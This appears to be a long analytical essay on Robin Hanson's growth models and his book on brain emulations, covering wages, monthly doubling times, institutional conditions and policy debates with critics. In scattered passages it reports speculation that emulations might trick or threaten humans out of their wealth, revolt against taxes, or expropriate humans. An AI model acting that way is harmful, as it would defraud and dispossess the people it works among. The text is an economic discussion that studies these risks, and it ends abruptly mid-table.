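Even if output per human grew only 2.8% a year, the same shift would take about six years. It would take about 15 years if the human advantage varied by a factor of 100 instead of three. So the four-year figure depends mainly on how flat the plateau is, and Hanson chose the factor of three as an illustration rather than measuring it.

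In Hanson's example, human wages would fall by only a quarter, because a(b) triples while computer prices drop to a fourth of their earlier level. This seems a small drop for people who have lost half of all job types, and it assumes that everyone who loses a job immediately moves to one that machines can't yet do. Wages fall steeply later, when people run out of such jobs.

The history of automation poses a problem for all models of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that people have been automating work since the industrial revolution, yet growth rates and capital's share of income have stayed roughly steady. A term in Hanson's second version may explain this, because it holds growth down while the human advantage at the border is rising quickly, as it would early on. If so, the long history of gradual automation is little help in predicting what happens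 on a plateau.

### Jobs kept for humans, and learning by doing

Some customers may insist on being served by a person, perhaps for status. Hanson represents this by letting α̃ fall from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Growth drops to 31% a year, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages are now α̃Y/H, so they rise with output. If the human share of output dropped to a fifth of its old level overnight, pay would fall by 80% and then recover in about five and a half years. A modest preference for human service therefore reverses the model's long-run prediction about wages but barely changes its prediction about growth. Only biological humans would benefit, because emulations would still earn the machine wage.

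Hanson also lets people choose their working hours. They work less as wages become negligible, but this makes little difference because their labour no longer matters to output.

He gets far more dramatic results when technology improves with experience. In this variant, A rises with the economy's total past output, raised to the power φ, and P falls with the total past use of computers, raised to the power ψ. The growth rate becomes

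ln′Y = α̃ ln′H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ)).

Hanson picks φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because they reproduce the familiar doubling time of 16 years. He then lets machines take over a small share of human work, so that α̃ falls from 0.25 to 0.241. The doubling time drops to 13 months, whereas the same change in the main model shortens it only to 14 years. At α̃ = 0.24 the fraction's denominator turns negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

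Changing one exponent by 0.001 is enough to take the variant from a 13-month doubling time to no answer, so its numbers can't be much use as a forecast. The variant does show that fixing the rate of technical progress keeps Hanson's main estimate low, which is why he returns to fixed rates.

In a last variant he separates hardware from software, and human labour from education. The conclusions about growth and wages stay the same.

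### The simplifications

Hanson calls his estimates conservative. That is mostly fair for growth, but several of his simplifications make the changeover look quicker and smoother than it would be.

He ignores depreciation. If hardware wore out at 20% a year, the required earnings would be (I + 0.20 − ln′P)P. At 10% interest, that is 45% more than without depreciation, enough to delay the changeover by about a year. The steady growth rate afterwards wouldn't change, because with a constant rate of wear the wage would still fall at the same rate as P.

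He also assumes that new capital of every kind can be used as soon as it is paid for, although chip factories and power stations take years to build. When investors have to wait for their income, wages must be higher before they will order new capital, so ignoring the delay speeds up the changeover. Again, this has little effect on the eventual growth rate.

Hanson assumes a constant interest rate only for steady growth. In the example he gives to justify this assumption, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate. If impatience is 2% a year, interest would rise from about 6% before the changeover to 47% after it. That would double what a machine must earn for a given P. Computer prices would have to fall for two years to offset this, and wages could hold up for that long before they began to follow P down.

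With the same figures, investment would have to take about 74% of output, compared with 36% before. Hanson studied saving separately in a companion model. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes two modes of growth in that model, a slow one in which people's impatience limits investment and a fast one in which returns are so high that people save a great deal and only total wealth limits investment. But 74% is an average for the whole economy, and households whose wages are collapsing can hardly save at that rate.

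Diminishing returns slow growth. Hanson's exponents implicitly assign 23% of output's response to some fixed input, whereas Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's economy below 5%. A smaller share for the fixed input would mean much faster growth. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who need not lower wages once the capital stock has caught up. But if land is scarce, each additional worker, human or machine, reduces the land available per worker, which pushes wages down.

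The model also leaves out machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that Hanson's equations treat computers as skilled labour of human quality and don't account for what smarter minds might invent. That omission probably lowers the growth estimate. Hanson says he hasn't considered new kinds of jobs either. These might support human wages for a time, but Trammell and Korinek argue that machines with all the underlying human abilities could do the new jobs too.

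### Consumers, mortgages and the four-year switch

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford, who had just written a book on automation, challenged the model on other grounds in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009). He argued that workers are also consumers, so if wages collapse, spending will too, and firms that foresee fewer customers won't invest. Hanson replied in *Take Both Econ Tech Seriously*, on Overcoming Bias, that the owners of capital gain whatever share of income labour loses, and that producers can make what the rich want instead.

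Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange about long-run growth. Consumption in his model is a smaller share of output after the changeover, but it still grows by 45% a year, so investors do have future customers. Because the model assumes full employment throughout, it doesn't show that the economy reaches that growth rate without a slump.

In *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, Ford (2009) then considered the jump from 25% to 75% of jobs within four years. He imagined unemployment passing 15% and then 20%. Homeowners who expect to lose their jobs would stop paying their mortgages and hoard the money, reasoning that lenders can't evict everyone, and renters would do the same. Hanson added a reply to his post. He conceded that "a sudden unanticipated change would be disruptive" but denied that disruption implies falling production. Ford responded with a graph of American output,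 which had just fallen in the financial crisis.

The crisis shows that production can fall in a disruption. Hanson's model can't rule this out, because nobody in it enters the changeover already in debt. A mortgage commits a household to fixed payments out of future wages. If repayments take 30% of a household's pay and that pay starts to halve every two years, they take all of it after about three and a half years. Whether Ford's wave of defaults would follow depends on how much else people own and on what governments do, and the model includes neither.

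### The repayment condition

The model also relies on machine workers' debts being paid. The step from the return on computers to the wage, Y_L = Y_M, works only if investors will pay for machine workers whenever the expected wage covers the cost. Hanson writes that this requires the people who finance the machines to "be repaid from the wages such machines will earn". The worker may be somebody's property or a free mind, and the essay for IEEE Spectrum mentions "repossession" and eviction for free minds that stop paying. In either case, somebody must enforce a claim against a worker with human abilities and, if it is an emulation, human motives.

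A working legal order is therefore part of the equation for wages. Hanson has no symbol for it because he assumes away all uncertainty, but one is easy to add. Let λ be the yearly chance that an investor loses a machine and its earnings for good, through default, theft or a change in the law. The wage must then satisfy

wage = (I + λ − ln′P)P.

With interest at 47%, a risk λ of 10% a year raises the required wage by 12%. A λ of 50% raises it by about 60%, but falling computer prices would offset that increase in less than a year and a half. As long as the risk is steady, long-run growth stays at 45%, so the economy could keep growing at that rate despite a good deal of fraud and default. But if investors expect no repayment at all, they build no machine workers, U stays at zero and growth remains at 4.3%.

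The equation also implies how long a lender needs legal protection. After the changeover, a machine worker earns about 82% of its purchase price a year at first, and less as wages fall, so it pays back its price in about 19 months, before interest. A lender who is confident in the courts for the next few years therefore has enough reason to finance one. But biological humans who plan to live on their capital need the same protection for the rest of their lives.

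## How long the emulation economy is meant to last

Human investors would need working courts for much longer than the time Hanson's 2016 book covers. His account has three periods: the transition to emulated labour, an emulation era in which output doubles about once a month, and whatever follows, which he does not try to describe.

### The period the book describes

MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book on the emulation era, *The Age of Em*, places the book's scenario "modestly far into a post-em-transition world". The chapter summaries on Hanson's website give a rough idea of when that is. Almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once copies of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers know about 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. The transition lasts at least until wages reach that level.

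Hanson told MIT IDE that the transition could take just five years. He had already sketched one of about that length in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). In that illustration, the new kind of growth first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the annual growth rate by 6%, from 4.7% to about 5%, a change statisticians could easily miss. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson therefore advises people to acquire assets or insurance without waiting for clear signs of the transition.

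Hanson gives the emulation era only a year or two of calendar time, so biological humans could spend longer in the upheaval that leads to it than in the settled period the book describes.

Hanson told MIT IDE that he did not know what would happen after the emulation era. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a blog post answering Caplan's criticisms, he writes that even if humans survive the era, he can say little about what comes next. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, he says he offers no "long term assurances" and calls his subject the "early em era".

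### A month from factories

Hanson arrives at a doubling time of about a month in two ways, one of which starts from how fast factories can reproduce themselves. He estimates, in a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan's review, quotes a related calculation. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks.

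With emulations, factories could produce workers as fast as they produce the machines those workers run. Hanson also expects fiercer competition to weed out inefficient firms and methods sooner, which Caplan finds reasonable in a later post at Econlib. Hanson says the speed of emulated minds matters much less than people tend to assume, because somebody still has to build the extra hardware that a faster mind needs.

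But a machine shop doesn't make its own steel, electricity or building. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, accounts for these inputs. It uses official tables showing what each of 398 sectors of the American economy buys from the others, adds the equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, and calculates the fastest rate at which all of them could grow together if machines did all the work. With present production methods and intensive use of equipment, that rate is 0.788 a year, compounded continuously, so the economy doubles in ten and a half months. If people consume a moderate share of output, the doubling time is around two years. These figures are close to the 18 months in Hanson's earlier growth model.

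The analysis also gives two examples of what monthly doubling would involve. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, which is considered very fast. If the economy doubled every month, it would become about 45 times larger in that time. With current methods, quadrupling the economy, which would take two months at Hanson's rate, would largely exhaust the world's oil.

The analysis deliberately assumes no technical progress, so it doesn't rule out a doubling time of one month. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. It describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then runs fully robotic factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. Growth speeds up at each stage. Hanson also relies on further innovation for the faster rates he mentions. His factory figures show that some important machines can be copied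 within months, but a whole economy would need better technology than anyone now has to double in one month.

### A month from past eras

Hanson bases the other estimate on history. He divides the human past into foraging, farming and industrial eras, and assumes that the next era will speed up growth by about as much as farming and industry did. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years among foragers and every 910 years among farmers, and has doubled roughly every 15 years since industry began.

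Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of 247 (225,000 / 910), and industry by a factor of 61 (910 / 15). If the next speed-up resembles the arrival of farming, the new doubling time is 15 years divided by 247, or about three weeks. If it resembles the arrival of industry, the doubling time is three months. The book, however, gives a range of one week to one month for this method.

The shorter times in the 1998 paper come from a different estimate of industrial growth. Hanson fits two models to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One simply adds up several exponential curves, each standing for one mode of growth. The other combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

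C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The economy switches to the faster mode abruptly if a is large and very gradually if a is close to zero. The best fit for the arrival of farming is 2.4, a sharp change. For industry it is 0.094, so gradual that the new mode would not overtake the old one until 2020. In this model, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the familiar figure of 15 years is longer because the changeover is unfinished. Starting from 6.3 years, the same rule gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

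The model that only adds growth curves needs two of them to describe the industrial revolution, one doubling every 58 years and the other every 15. It therefore has two accelerations, each much smaller than the single one in the other model. If the next acceleration is as large as the first of these, the economy will double every year, or every four years if it is as large as the second.

| Estimate | Next doubling time |
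|---|---|
| Hanson, adding the curves | 18 days to 4 years |
| Hanson, gradual or sharp changeovers | 9 to 16 days |
| *The Age of Em*, from past eras | 1 week to 1 month |
| Rounded doubling times of 225,000, 910 and 15 years | 3 weeks to 3 months |

The longest of these times, four years, is about 209 times the shortest, one week. Hanson prefers the model with changeovers, though the evidence for it is slight. Its average error is 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the model that adds the curves, and both have the same number of adjustable parameters. When he fitted each model only to data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000 and the other predicted 35-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. World output has also shown no sign since then of approaching a six-year doubling time.

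Hanson's published figures have varied accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing list post from June 1998, he wrote that the next doubling time might be between one month and four years. The economist Arnold Kling (2004), in *Nonlinear Think*, passed on a range of seven to sixteen days. In a December 2000 abstract, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a fast new mode, which seems about right. A growth modeller commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the long-run data were so bad that fancy mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

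For the rest of the book, Hanson simply chooses one month as a concrete figure to work with.

### Bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks and thinks something as simple as zoning could stop it. He points out that even the places with the friendliest laws, where Hanson might expect emulations to go, have plenty of regulations, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations are limited too. If emulations turned out to be bad at any one crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

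Caplan also objects to Hanson's evidence. Almost all fantastic claims are false, he argues, so a forecaster should start with a very low probability for this one and raise it only on strong grounds. He thinks Hanson's two estimates are much too weak to justify raising it.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument could have ruled out faster growth from farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation may likewise delay the emulation economy, but the book is about what happens afterwards. He doubts that every government would keep its obstacles, because a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world. He suspects that Caplan's low probability rests only on intuition, and that Caplan would have been just as sceptical about manned flight in 1850.

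In his reply to Hanson, Caplan observes that people were already flying in 1850 (he presumably means in balloons). He adds that doubling the economy every month means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He grants emulations a 1% chance of appearing within a century and, if they do, considers one in a million a generous probability for monthly doubling. He thinks Hanson is applying growth theory mechanically to a situation it was never designed for.

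Hanson's historical parallel is a good answer to the claim that growth can't speed up a great deal, but it doesn't show that growth can reach any particular rate. An economy that doubles every month leaves far less time to remove each obstacle than the farmers and industrialists had. Caplan's guess that the growth rate might not even double looks too low if emulations can do all human work. In the LessWrong calculation, which leaves out zoning and politics, existing technology allows many times today's growth, but the United States would need several years to shift its industry towards the mines, metalworks and machine makers that such growth requires.

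### The same growth on two clocks

Suppose that Hanson's month is right, so that 12 doublings make the economy 4,096 times larger in an objective year. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, however, a month is 1,000 / 12, or about 83, subjective years. At s times human speed, growth per subjective year is

2^(12/s) − 1,

which for s = 1,000 is about 0.83%.

| Speed relative to a human | Subjective time per doubling | Growth per subjective year | Subjective length of a two-year era |
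|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4,096-fold | 2 years |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 8.7% | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.83% | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 830 years | 0.083% | 20,000 years |

By Hanson's estimate, a typical emulation would therefore see its economy grow less than a fifth as fast as the industrial economy does, but about ten times as fast as a farming economy. Someone who works for 45 years today sees output grow roughly eightfold, while an emulation with a career of one subjective century would see it grow a little more than twofold. Its skills would stay useful for most of its career, which is partly why Hanson expects emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed. According to the summaries on his website, the jobs of much slower emulations would change before their careers ended.

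For an emulation that had retired to a thousandth of human speed, the economy would double every 44 subjective minutes, and the whole emulation era would pass in less than a subjective day.

Biological humans would also have a very strong incentive to save, while fast emulations would have almost none. If investments grow as fast as the economy, a human who waits one year has 4,096 times as much money, but a fast emulation that waits one subjective year gains only 0.83%. Physical work would not speed up in proportion to the emulation's thinking, so a factory that takes 168 days to build would take 460 subjective years. Many emulation generations would also pass in one human year, which Caplan thinks would make the expropriation of humans likely.

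### Why a year or two

Hanson also bases his figure for the length of the emulation era on past eras. Eras with faster growth have been shorter, and each has lasted for a broadly similar number of doublings of the economy. The foraging era had about nine doublings in two million years. In his blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson puts the farming era at 7,000 to 10,000 years and the industrial era at 160 to 240 years so far. At his doubling times, that is 8 to 11 doublings for farming and 11 to 16 for industry. At one doubling a month, an emulation era of 8 to 16 doublings would last 8 to 16 months. An era of two years would have 24 doublings, which would make the economy nearly 17 million times larger.

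By the same reasoning, the era would last much longer if emulation economies doubled more slowly. With one doubling a year, as in the LessWrong analysis, 8 to 16 doublings take 8 to 16 years. With one every four years, they take 32 to 64 years, which could be most of a human lifetime. So if critics persuaded Hanson that growth would be slower, he would also have to accept that human investors would need the emulation economy's courts and markets for longer.

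According to Slate Star Codex, the era could end with a catastrophe, superintelligent AI, or some development too strange for Hanson to predict. Hanson looks for hints in earlier eras. He notices that one invention for calculating and one for communicating spread in roughly the middle of each. Foragers acquired reasoning and language, farmers mathematics and writing, and industrial societies computers and electronic communication. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but he finds it hard to imagine the following era without them.

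He suggests two candidates for the emulation era. One is a language for expressing and manipulating brain states that would let emulations share thoughts directly and use extra hardware to help them think. The other is something like a betting market that combines many people's beliefs about many connected questions. He calls these crude speculations from three data points.

The economy would also reach physical limits before long. A commenter on *Caplan on Age of Em* estimated that if industry could process as much material as the world's cement production, two billion tons a year, and doubled every month, it could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years.

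### Whether designed AI would end it at once

Hanson thinks the economy would double many times before emulated researchers designed an AI better than any emulation. Many of his readers expect them to do so quickly, ending the era almost as soon as it begins. Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the past 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total. He expects emulations to arrive when AI is less than halfway there.

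He then assumes that AI will keep progressing in step with the rest of the economy. At 15 years per doubling, the economy doubles 20 times in three centuries. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which take ten months at one a month. But part of the emulation economy's growth would come from building more hardware and running more copies, which doesn't advance AI design. If that part is half of all growth, the remaining progress takes twenty months instead of ten. A typical emulation would experience those twenty months as more than 1,600 years.

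Hanson gives two answers to the objection that someone could finish the job in an instant by running a million brilliant researchers at a million times human speed. This would take as much hardware as a trillion emulations at human speed, so the economy would first have to grow enormously. Extra researchers also add less and less. He cites cases in which progress rises only with about the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 times as many produce ten times as much progress.

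Diminishing returns alone would not stop faster AI research from ending the era early. If the emulation economy put 100 times as large a share of its resources into AI research, the square-root rule would still speed that research up tenfold, and the ten months of remaining work would take one month. Hanson's estimate of a less than twofold speed-up also depends on his claims that formal research produces only a small part of useful innovation and that progress in AI depends on progress in many other fields.

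Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that Hanson sets aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which put human-level AI less than 50 years away, in favour of informal conversations. Hanson does not scrutinise emulation as closely. He bases his estimate that it might take about a century on the views of a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander can tell, asks no neuroscientist. The book's only cited evidence for diminishing returns is a study of government-funded crop research. Alexander argues that private research often has much larger effects, and that a richer economy with better tools should make faster progress in AI than the past 20 years suggest.

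There is better evidence for diminishing returns than that crop study. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* calls it a "first-order fact" that research productivity is falling sharply. It also cites work by Erdil and Besiroglu showing that growth can keep accelerating if the fall is slow enough. Neither finding shows how much work remains before AI matches people. Hanson's ten months depend most on that amount, and his estimate that the work would take centuries now looks far too long.

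If so little work remains on AI that it arrives before emulations, the emulation era never begins. Alexander thinks this order is more likely, because engineers built cars and aeroplanes without first copying muscles or birds. In a passage reproduced by Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson scornfully describes one version of the idea, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI design and rapidly pulls ahead of everyone else. His book compares this to a comic book villain's plot. Alexander replies that it is no weirder than a civilisation going from humans to emulations in a year or two.

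When the writer Calum Chace called Hanson's confidence about the order of events dogmatic, Hanson answered in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting one event before another is no more dogmatic than expecting the reverse. He replied to Alexander that the likelihood of the scenario is an auxiliary topic, and that he claims less expertise on it than on the consequences of cheap emulations. Setting likelihood aside is reasonable in a book about wages, cities and firms, but it is less helpful for estimating the length of the era, because how long emulations would remain the best workers depends on when something better would replace them.

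## What the models assume stays stable

Hanson's predictions depend on several things staying stable while the economy changes, and "stability" can refer to any of them. An *economic equilibrium* is a set of prices and quantities that nobody has a reason to change. In the contract lawyer example, the wage settles at $15,000 because lenders finance more copies when it is higher, and some copies can't pay for their hardware when it is lower. *Institutional continuity* means that property, contract, courts and public order keep working through the transition. *Peace* means no large-scale organised fighting.

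A market can reach equilibrium without institutional continuity. Suppose 20 million emulated lawyers each earn $15,000 a year and pay $5,000 of it as interest to the investors who financed their hardware. A group of army officers then seizes every computer and loan contract and claims the interest. The lawyers keep paying $5,000 each. If new lenders trust the officers not to seize anything more, the wage stays at $15,000 and clients still want 20 million lawyers. But the $100 billion a year in interest now goes to the officers, and the investors are left with nothing.

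The wage can also stabilise during a war. If two cities destroy a tenth of each other's data-centre hardware every year, lenders will want an extra 10% a year to cover their losses. The break-even wage rises to $20,000 and stays there while the war continues at the same intensity.

In both examples, property is still secure enough for somebody to keep lending. Low wages and fast growth require that security, but only the prediction that biological humans will grow rich requires the same people to remain owners throughout.

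Hanson describes the equilibrium after the transition. In a talk on the book, he explained that people in a transition are harder to predict because they are anxious and don't know where they are going. That is a sensible reason for his focus, but the focus leaves out the period when institutions would be under the most strain.

In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told a reader that his growth model gave the same results whether or not thinking machines were slaves. He is right about growth and wages, since a machine has to earn the cost of its hardware whoever owns it, but ownership does affect who ends up rich.

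According to *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, the book's scenario keeps things as they are unless another part of it gives a compelling reason for change, so courts and property survive by default. The review describes the prediction of rapid growth as fairly robust to social details, and suggests looking for the smallest changes in the assumptions that would transform the outcome.

### Six institutional conditions

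| Condition | Stated or implied by Hanson | What suffers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts enforce loans to copies | Stated | Human wealth fails; wages fall later and growth slows |
| Owners keep their hardware and shares | Mostly implied | Human wealth fails |
| Owners can prevent the theft of copies | Stated | Returns on training fail, and growth may slow |
| Law permits copying somewhere | Stated | Low wages and fast growth both fail |
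| Many firms and clans compete | Stated | Cheap labour fails, and growth slows |
| No war destroys capital faster than the economy replaces it | Implied | Fast growth and human wealth both fail |

In 1994, Hanson argued that a large part of emulations' wages could go to repaying loans if emulations competed and the law didn't restrict investors too much. Lenders might refuse any emulation with a copy that had deliberately defaulted, or they might lend to a whole clan. He noted that the law would have to allow both.

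Without enforceable loans, a clan could still grow by saving. A lawyer who owns her computer, earns $100,000 a year and spends $10,000 on upkeep and consumption has $90,000 left for more computers at $50,000 each. If every copy did the same, the clan would multiply by 2.8 each year and grow from one member to a million in a little over 13 years, provided wages didn't fall in that time. With loans, it could grow as fast as factories supplied the computers. Wages would still fall if clans couldn't borrow, but later, and human lenders would earn nothing from the clans' growth.

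Hanson doesn't think every contract could be enforced. When an interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books asked whether emulations could agree at their creation to leave Earth after a year and a half, he said it wouldn't work. A loan is easier to enforce, because a particular lender loses money if the borrower defaults and will sue.

In the growth model, owners of capital receive its full return and no thief or government takes it from them, so the model assumes secure property rights. The summaries of Hanson's 2016 book on his website predict that surveillance, secure operating systems and tiny identity tags will protect property better than today's methods. These would help against burglars, but they wouldn't protect property from a legislature or from the officers in the example. Hanson argues separately that emulations would leave human property alone.

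A thief who stole one emulation could make millions of copies of it, so Hanson imagined that emulations would prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and would avoid travelling as data without strong encryption. Theft would push wages down further, because a thief would only have to pay for the copies' upkeep. People who had paid to train an emulated lawyer, for example, would lose money, because they could not recover the cost of the training while thieves sold the same lawyer's work for less.

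Fear of theft might also discourage volunteers. In his talk, Hanson argued that the first scans would probably destroy the original brain and that people would agree to be scanned only if they expected not to become slaves. Mass slavery could therefore happen only if the volunteers had not foreseen it. He also thought slavery would bring little profit once free workers earned only subsistence wages.

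Hanson assumes that governments will permit copying. The lawyer in his 1994 paper keeps making copies "if not forcibly prevented", and Hanson later told an audience that he was describing what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it". He said that if governments limited copying everywhere, the few emulations would all be rich, human workers would keep their wages, and the economy would grow at about its present rate.

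Hanson assumes that many firms compete. If one firm controlled all the hardware instead, it could still pay each copy the bare minimum, but it would make fewer copies and charge clients more. Growth would slow, and the firm's shareholders would take most of the gains.

*War.* Hanson expects some wars, fought mostly through computer networks because physical fighting would seem very slow to emulations. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, lists possible conflicts between cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans.

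The growth prediction requires only that the economy rebuild faster than war destroys it. If output doubles every month, a war that destroys half of all capital sets the economy back one month, and one that destroys 99.9% sets it back ten months, as long as the survivors still have designs, power and trained minds. Human investors would be at far greater risk, because they might lose the shares they live on and they have no archive copies of themselves.

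### Banning, delaying or taxing copies

Of the six conditions, permission to copy is the one voters could most easily withdraw. In 1994, Hanson noted that people already reacted badly to genetic modification and cheap foreign labour, and he expected a worse reaction when "machine-people" competed for their jobs. He preferred a tax to a ban, which might only move copying abroad, and argued that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal.

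How easily a ban would fail depends on the growth rate. Suppose a country with a thousandth of world output permits copying and every other country forbids it. If its economy doubles every month, it overtakes the rest of the world in about ten months, leaving little time to negotiate a treaty. If it doubles every year, that takes between ten and eleven years. So if critics are right that growth would be much slower than Hanson thinks, governments would have more time to agree on a ban.

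Enforcing a ban would still require inspecting computers worldwide, as Hanson described to Hughes. In his talk, Hanson called this "possible, but dangerous" and doubted that governments would develop the capacity in time. A ban could probably hold for some years while hardware is expensive, even if it eventually failed.

Hanson argued that delay makes the change more sudden because hardware prices keep falling while a ban is in force. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $1 million when the technology first works. The break-even wage, counting interest but not the machine's falling value, is $110,000, so copying starts only in the best-paid jobs. If hardware prices halve every two years, a ten-year ban brings the cost to $31,250 and the break-even wage to about $13,100. When the ban ends, emulations can undercut nearly every worker at once. Hanson thought such sudden changes were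 more likely to bring military and social instability.

This argument is much weaker if hardware is already cheap when emulation becomes possible. If the hardware costs $50,000 then, the break-even wage is $15,000 without a ban and about $10,200 after a ten-year ban. A lawyer who earns $100,000 faces a collapse in pay either way.

Which case applies depends on which technology is ready last. According to the chapter summaries on Hanson's website, people will see the transition coming if computers or scanners are last, though it will be broad with computers and narrower with scanners. If models of brain cells are last, the transition will be narrow and take people by surprise. Progress on cell models has been the slowest so far, so a surprise looks likely with or without a ban.

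In a footnote to the 1994 article, Hanson expects delay to make machines that build things atom by atom arrive less suddenly, because ordinary factories would improve in the meantime and be less far behind. The same could happen with emulation if ordinary software took over many jobs during a ban, because fewer human wages would be left for emulations to undercut.

He also expected delay to increase inequality among the people hoping to found large clans. With cheap hardware, even the earliest emulations could run very fast. If the first lawyer scanned runs at 100 times human speed, a rival scanned a year later is a century behind in experience, rather than the one year it would be at human speed. A few dozen early emulations might then fill almost every kind of job.

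But falling prices could also help latecomers. Hanson says early emulations would dominate partly because scanning costs much more than copying. If scanners got cheaper during the delay, many more people could enter at the start. He expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages even without a delay. A delay might change who founds those clans, but it would make little difference to a human lawyer who never intended to be scanned.

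### Compensating the losers

Hanson's case for a tax relies on total wealth growing enough to make almost everyone better off. In the contract lawyer example, a million human lawyers each lose $100,000 a year, or $100 billion in total. A tax of $5,000 on each of 20 million copies would raise that amount. But the tax would push the break-even wage up to $20,000, so clients would want fewer copies. If they wanted 15 million, the tax would raise $75 billion, or three-quarters of what the lawyers lost. Clients would still pay only $20,000 for work that used to cost them $100,000, so they could afford to make up the rest.

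Hanson admits that the main difficulty is identifying the losers. He writes that governments have "often failed to find such win-win deals" and could well fail again. Even among lawyers, it isn't obvious who has lost. A law student has lost a career but no salary, and a lawyer whose million copies all have jobs may have lost nothing.

Copies could also escape the tax by moving to another country over a data link, so Hanson's objection to bans applies to taxes too. But a tax that half the copies escape still raises half the money, whereas a ban that misses a few copies has failed. The rate would have to stay moderate, because Hanson warns in the same article that heavy taxes on emulations might provoke them to revolt.

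When an audience member asked about a basic income, Hanson replied that the money would quickly run out if emulations also received it and could copy themselves freely. A government would have to limit copying or exclude emulations from benefits that their own taxes funded. Excluding them fits badly with his advice to integrate emulations as fully as possible into human society.

People could instead insure themselves beforehand. Hanson suggests letting them exchange some of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, so they would own part of the wealth that emulations create. He points out that tax rules encourage people to put their savings into a house, and that some would choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians rescue them. In his talk, he said that people who owned nothing but their ability to work would starve without insurance or some sharing arrangement. He expected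 some places to make such arrangements and others not to, as in the past.

If compensation is that uncertain, the case for delay becomes stronger. Delay mostly wastes wealth that everybody could have shared if losers can count on payment, but if they can't, each year of delay gives people who may otherwise get nothing another year of wages and allows more time to set up the insurance. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI that can replace most human labour. The company, which develops such systems, writes that when disruption is large and the tools of redistribution are imperfect, economic theory favours steering or sequencing the technology's introduction. Hanson's 1994 article describes such imperfect tools but still recommends against delay.

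### Speeding up and smoothing the transition

By 2016, Hanson was recommending that people help the transition as well as tolerate it. In the summaries on his website, he advises governments to speed up research on cell models, encourage people to diversify their investments, and mix human and emulation institutions. He recommends speeding up cell models because he thinks they would cause the greatest surprise if they came last. According to MIT IDE, he also recommended that countries be ready to relax regulation quickly so that emulation can develop nearby.

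Hanson also told his audience that if large parts of the world tried to stop emulation, the emulations that succeeded anyway might resent humans and treat them worse later. A smooth transition might leave them grateful. This is a reason not to persecute existing emulations, but it is less clear why they would resent a government for having waited before creating them.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) objects to a proposal in Hanson's *The Age of Em* for subsidies to "speed the arrival of this transition" and to make it smoother, more equal and more transparent. Baum calls this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". He expects emulations to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, and complains that Hanson never considers in any detail whether creating them would be good. In *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that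 he tried not to take much of a position on the emulation world's overall value, and that he reviews many ways of judging it in a section near the end of the book.

That reply doesn't answer the objection, since paying to bring something forward only makes sense if it is worth having. Baum's criticism also doesn't depend on his fear of trickery, because bringing emulation forward can make the transition less smooth even if emulations are honest. If faster research on cell models brought emulation forward by 20 years, the change might surprise fewer people, but they would have 20 fewer years to diversify their savings and pass the necessary laws. Subsidies for insurance and transparency wouldn't shorten that time, and they would be useful whether emulation came early or late.

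### When a lawsuit takes a year

Institutions could also fail because they are slow. Suppose a firm wrongly keeps $1 million of an investor's money. She sues, wins after a year, and receives the $1 million plus 10% interest. If the firm had paid on time, she could have invested the money and earned a return equal to the economy's growth rate.

| Economy doubles every | What her $1 million would have become | Share she recovers |
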